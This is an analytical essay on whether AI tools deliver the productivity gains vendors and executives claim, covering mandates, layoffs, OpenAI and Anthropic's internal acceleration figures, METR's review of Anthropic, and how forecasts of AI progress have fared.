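Buyers can also be too optimistic about their own organisations. Hamel and Zanini cite surveys by the bank UBS in which 84% of firms expected to be using AI "in production at scale" within 12 months. A year later, in March 2026, only 19% were. The surveys may have covered different firms, and "at scale" is vague, but these problems don't easily explain such a large gap.

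Some executives act on their expectations for AI by requiring employees to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the software company Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

### The productivity pressure paradox

An AI mandate can be counterproductive if it leaves people no time to learn. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) call this the "productivity pressure paradox" in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*. Managers set tighter deadlines because they expect an AI tool to make developers faster. The developers then have no time to find out where the tool helps, so they return to familiar methods and the expected gain doesn't happen.

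Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours to learn a tool that will then save four hours a week. The developer recovers that time after five weeks of using the tool. But if the manager expects the savings immediately and adds four hours of work to each week, the developer has 44 hours of work and can't spare another 20 to learn the tool, so the manager doesn't get the gain it would have produced.

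Miller and colleagues interviewed 54 developers at a large software company in 2025. They chose pairs of developers who worked on the same team, had similar jobs and used the same programming language. One member of each pair used GitHub Copilot often and the other rarely. Over eight weeks, the typical frequent user opened Copilot on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on 5.5.

Many described the paradox from experience. One called it a "chicken or egg problem", because learning to use the tool better would save time but also took time. Another felt too pressed by deadlines to explore, and after some discouraging attempts would decide to "just get this done". A developer quoted in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) worked for a company that encouraged AI use but "has never offered any training on how to do it". By contrast, some of the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed had three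 to five days a semester set aside for learning, and several found it useful to watch a colleague do one of their team's ordinary tasks with AI.

The interviews are good evidence that developers experience this pressure, but weaker evidence that it reduces the gain from AI, because Miller and colleagues didn't measure anybody's output or compare teams under more and less pressure. The two people in each pair also worked in the same team, usually with the same manager, yet one of them used the tool a lot, so pressure can't be the whole explanation.

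The company that told its developers to double their output reached that target, but it also paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments. Its success is therefore compatible with the paradox, which concerns pressure without support. The gain kept growing as developers used AI more and reached the target only in the tenth month, so a short break from deadlines may not be enough to escape the paradox.

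Some people respond to pressure by working longer. Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track software work, studied more than 500 developers who had adopted AI. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests but also submitted 19.6% more code outside their normal hours, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, said interviews suggested that employers' expectations were contributing to the longer hours. The figures alone are ambiguous, because if all code submissions rose as much as pull requests did, the share submitted outside normal hours fell slightly.

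### Silence and inflated use

People under pressure to use AI may also hide their difficulties. One developer in Miller and colleagues' study said they had never discussed their experiences of the tool with teammates, and guessed that each of them assumed the others could use it. If several people on a team privately struggle, each may think the problem is theirs alone, and their manager will hear no complaints.

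The researchers didn't tell participants that they were also interviewing a teammate, partly to protect those who rarely used the tool. They believed that an employee could suffer for admitting to rarely using it, although they didn't document any case of this.

Pressure could inflate reported use as well. The study's records counted days of Copilot use, so a day with one trivial request counted as much as a day with eight hours of work. An employee who fears being fired for not using AI could make such a request every morning. This is plausible, but neither the interviews nor the records show how often it happens. A company could check by comparing its usage records with an anonymous survey that asks staff how often they use AI only so that the records show it.

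Middle managers are best placed to notice both problems and may have the least reason to report them. If a manager's superiors have promised the board a 20% saving, reporting 3% may look like failure even when 3% is a good result for the team. Surveys rarely separate middle managers from executives or other staff, so there is little evidence on this point.

### Resistance or bad tools

Vendors and users disagree about who is to blame when gains fall short. Peck points out that Anthropic's share-offering document lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. This explanation suits a vendor, since it implies that the product works and customers need to change. However, companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic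 or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The remark about resistance therefore doesn't show that Anthropic considers it the main problem.

Users more often cite problems with the tools. In *The Fast and Spurious*, one developer compared AI to a "genius graduate" who doesn't understand the business. Another resented spending more time reviewing a colleague's AI-written document than the colleague had spent on it.

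Miller and colleagues' pairs provide some evidence in the vendors' favor. Both developers in a pair had the same tool and worked in the same team, and the frequent user often kept trying after a failure that led the other to give up. So the tool was at least usable for work like theirs. But frequent use doesn't prove a gain, as METR's first trial showed. Five of the nine researchers work for Microsoft, whose subsidiary sells Copilot. Their conclusion that companies should give more support is reasonable, but it also serves the seller's interests.

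Some resistance is a sensible response to a tool's limits. Hornby described banks that hold back because they might be liable if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. A vendor and a bank might disagree about whether the problem is resistance to change or an unreliable product. A more reliable agent or a clear rule about who pays for mistakes would reduce the bank's concern.

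A company could test the two explanations on its own staff by randomly giving some teams a better model and others time and help to learn the existing one, then comparing how much finished work each group produced. The users would be right about the tools if the better model helped more, while the vendors would have a stronger case if training did.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Job cuts that a company attributes to AI don't prove a gain from it, even if fewer people now do the work, because the cuts may have other causes and the work may suffer. Ma and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. As investment announcements became more frequent, so did job cuts that companies attributed to AI. Some companies cut jobs before they invested, to free up money for AI, so AI can't yet have made those workers unnecessary.

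The average change in share prices was close to zero when companies announced AI layoffs. Prices rose at some companies, including the payments firm Block, but fell or barely moved after more than half of the announcements. Investors therefore didn't generally treat AI layoffs as proof of large gains. A small reaction could also mean that they had expected the news or thought the savings would roughly match the harm.

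Ma argues that AI layoffs do considerable harm and undermine the gains companies hope to get from AI. After these layoffs, comments about AI in employees' Glassdoor reviews of their companies became sharply more negative. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive, while managers' optimism on calls with investors had no significant link to productivity.

The fall in employees' opinions is well supported, but its effect on productivity is less certain. A company in trouble may have both unhappy staff and low productivity, whatever it does with AI. People who write reviews may also be unusually angry or frightened.

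Executives have a plausible reason to blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, because a modernisation plan sounds better than weak sales. Ma's data can't show how often they do this. To back up its explanation, a company could publish how much work the affected teams completed per person before they started using AI, and again after they started but before the job cuts.

### The case for making big promises

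Large promises also have a respectable use, because some investments pay off only if other people invest too. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a data centre, and software firms are deciding whether to write programs for it. Each side would have to spend $10 million, and would get back $15 million if both invest but nothing if it invests alone.

If each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will invest, it expects to get back 0.5 × 15 = $7.5 million on a $10 million investment, so it keeps its money. If a confident promise raises that estimate to 80%, it expects to get back 0.8 × 15 = $12 million. Both then invest, and each makes a profit of $5 million.

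Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that came true partly because companies believed it. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that microchips would keep getting more complex at a steady rate, and companies paid for the research that this required.

Pollock and Williams object that this account makes it sound as if any prediction could come true if enough trusted people repeated it. The technology also has to work. If both sides in the example invested because of the same promise but got back only $6 million each, each would lose $4 million.

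A promise may come true too late for the people who relied on it. At the Gartner conference, the audience laughed at an old prediction that Western Governors University, an online institution, would transform higher education. The university has since become one of the largest in the United States, but colleges that changed their plans in the 1990s to compete with it would have acted many years too early.

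The defence is strongest for forecasts made to investors, who know they are taking a risk and can spread their money over several projects. It doesn't cover false statements about what a product already does. A hospital that buys an AI scribe because the vendor promises to save five minutes per visit is paying for that time now, not to help build a future technology, and has to schedule its doctors' appointments around the time the scribe actually saves.

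## What AI companies report about their own gains, and how forecasts have scored

Researchers at AI companies are among the heaviest users of the tools their companies sell. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. That is nearly sixty times what the software company with the doubling target spent on Claude Code per developer per working day in April. Reports from inside AI companies therefore come from people who know the tools well and hardly have to think about cost. The companies also want customers and investors to expect a lot.

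### OpenAI's count of completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

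In a September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI explained how it had measured success up to July. An AI agent (an "agentic classifier") judged whether each task succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI used the same method in November, an AI also judged those results, and the 46% covers only tasks with a clear outcome. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents clearly succeed at 23 and clearly fail at 27, and the other 50 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 23 ÷ 50 = 46%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%.

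The 46% also excludes tasks that succeeded with help. In the September data, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The 46% therefore understates how often agents were useful, though helping them took some of the researchers' time.

Some of the rise since March may be due to researchers delegating different tasks. Monitoring was one of the uses that had grown most between January and August. A team that delegated only serving code would see 25% of its tasks succeed. If monitoring later made up 39% of its tasks, the rate would rise to 46% even if the agents were no better than before:

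0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% = 46%

The actual change in tasks was surely less extreme, and OpenAI's models improved a lot over those months, so better agents probably explain much of the rise. The researchers also benefited from learning what to delegate, but a new customer won't get that benefit just by buying the same model.

Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time saved. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, a saving of 6%. At 46%, it takes 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. At the success rates for monitoring and serving code, the savings would be 62% and 8%. Two researchers at the same company could therefore reasonably disagree about whether agents are worth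 using. These figures assume that the researcher notices every failure.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team for three months of access. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each is worth about 1.7 times as much with agents. That is within METR's range of 1.4 to 2 for technical workers, but both results are opinions about hypothetical or unmeasured gains. OpenAI's respondents may also have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, in which case the factor would be smaller.

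In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI warns that its overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its activity counts. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had much more computing power than before. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This may be better evidence of progress than a count of code, because nobody had a target for attendance at office hours, but it can't show how much faster the research went.

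### Anthropic's code counts and staff surveys

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's index also relies partly on ratings by Claude.

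Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can produce. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

A simple example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work. Eight times the code with the same other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has doubled. If half of that useful code is for projects with little value, output is about 1.4 times its original level.

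Anthropic also asks staff how much its models help them and reports the answers in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to *wunan's shortform*, a forum post, one card gave a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among heavy users. The gap implies that a few people gave very high answers. METR checked answers of that kind in its own survey and doubted them.

Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about four times from a later model, Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, but without any AI. The essay considers this very unlikely.

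These surveys are small, with only 16 people answering the one for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic used staff survey results to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

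METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, change the framing and offer more finely graded answer options. It also asked for other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of Anthropic's evidence, including the survey, was not public.

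### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic later gave METR much more to examine. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. It did not try the unreleased models itself.

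METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can often grade. METR considers it very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

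The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look larger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

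METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the change. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. He borrows a model from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to:

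labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and Anthropic doubles its research computing, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46, which accounts for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. But the extra computing alone would have raised progress by a factor of only 2^0.45 = 1.37, so counting computing first leaves 63% of the increase for labour. AI may also deserve some credit for the extra computing if Anthropic bought it because AI was helping with research.

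### What readers can infer despite the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

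Even so, well-informed outsiders, free to reach their own conclusions, think the pace of progress has roughly doubled. The public evidence alone makes some acceleration likely, but a factor of 1.4 is about as easy to defend as a factor of 2. Anyone who prefers the higher estimate has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can check. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement within METR's team.

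METR also disclosed possible sources of bias. It could lose access to AI companies if it criticised the redactions, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up research. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

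A company that wants to sell AI has a reason to report large gains, but Anthropic's safety policy gives it a reason to be careful about reporting that its progress has doubled in speed. The policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In its share-offering document, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this review. The evidence can't show whether the policy influenced Anthropic's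 wording.

Customers are unlikely to see a similar doubling in their own work, because much of an AI company's work is raising scores on well-specified tasks, and a bank or hospital has few tasks with such scores. METR found that even at Anthropic, AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

### Most forecasters expected too little

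Forecasts are harder to adjust afterwards than staff surveys. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

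Todd was more optimistic about AI than most but still underestimated it. He had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Specialists were also surprised. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a newer model had reached about 12 hours, so 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings needed to get from 5 to 24 hours had already happened. The 12-hour estimate is very rough (interval 5.3 to 66). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by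 a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These errors are good evidence that recent forecasts of AI's abilities were too low, but the errors are not independent, because one unexpected improvement in AI can make hundreds of forecasts too low at once. If progress slowed next year, many of the same people's forecasts might prove too high.

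Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

AI company employees may know about unreleased models, but people with high hopes for AI are also more likely to join these companies, and employees may own shares in them. Todd's results are a reason to give employees' views more weight than the public's, with some allowance for optimism. An ordinary employer would still learn little from a Nobel-level discovery about how much time AI will save its staff.

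### The radiologists who kept their jobs

An earlier forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more of them than in 2016, The New York Times reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. The clinic's radiologists used AI to sharpen images and flag possible problems. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

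Hinton combined a forecast about AI's ability with one about jobs. AI became good at detecting some conditions in scans, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. A system that works in one hospital may also do worse in another.

Demand for scans can also grow. Suppose reading scans fills 40% of a radiologist's time and AI makes it 30% faster, which saves 12% of the total. If the amount of work grows by 3% a year, the hospital needs slightly more radiologists after five years than it did at the start:

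0.88 × 1.03^5 = 1.02

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result would change if a system did the whole job. They show why a student choosing a career in 2016 would have needed more than a correct forecast of AI's ability.

### Ability, revenue, jobs and customers' gains

The forecasts in the table concern different things, so some could be far too low while others were too high.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
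|---|---|---|
| AI's ability | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Vendors' revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Jobs | Hinton in 2016: no need to train more radiologists | 55% more radiologists at the Mayo Clinic by 2025 |
| Users' gains | METR's developers in early 2025: 24% less time per task | 19% more time per task |

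The last result covers only old tools and one group of developers, so it can't show that all forecasts of users' gains are too high. Executives have made forecasts for whole firms, but nobody can score the British executives' forecasts until early 2028.

Suppose a firm pays its 100 employees a total of $8 million a year and raises its spending on AI from $100,000 to $400,000 because the models have become much better. Staff now save 6% of their time, and half of that goes to useful work. The benefit is worth:

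0.06 × 0.50 × $8 million = $240,000

The firm employs as many people as before and loses $160,000 a year on the tools. The vendor's revenue from the firm has quadrupled, and forecasters who predicted that models would improve were right. If all the saved time went to useful work, the benefit would be $480,000, more than the tools cost, but the vendor's revenue would be the same.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. He argues that if price and value differ, the price is most likely lower, because competition from open-source models holds it down. This argument is sound for customers who know what they are getting, but a firm that has never measured its results pays according to the gain it expects, which may be wrong.

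Repeat spending would be better evidence than total revenue that AI pays off for customers. A vendor could take all the customers who first bought its tools in a given quarter, including those who later left, and publish how much they were spending a year later. It could report separately on customers who had compared work with and without the tools. If those customers kept spending at least as much as the others, the revenue would be much stronger evidence that AI was paying off for them.
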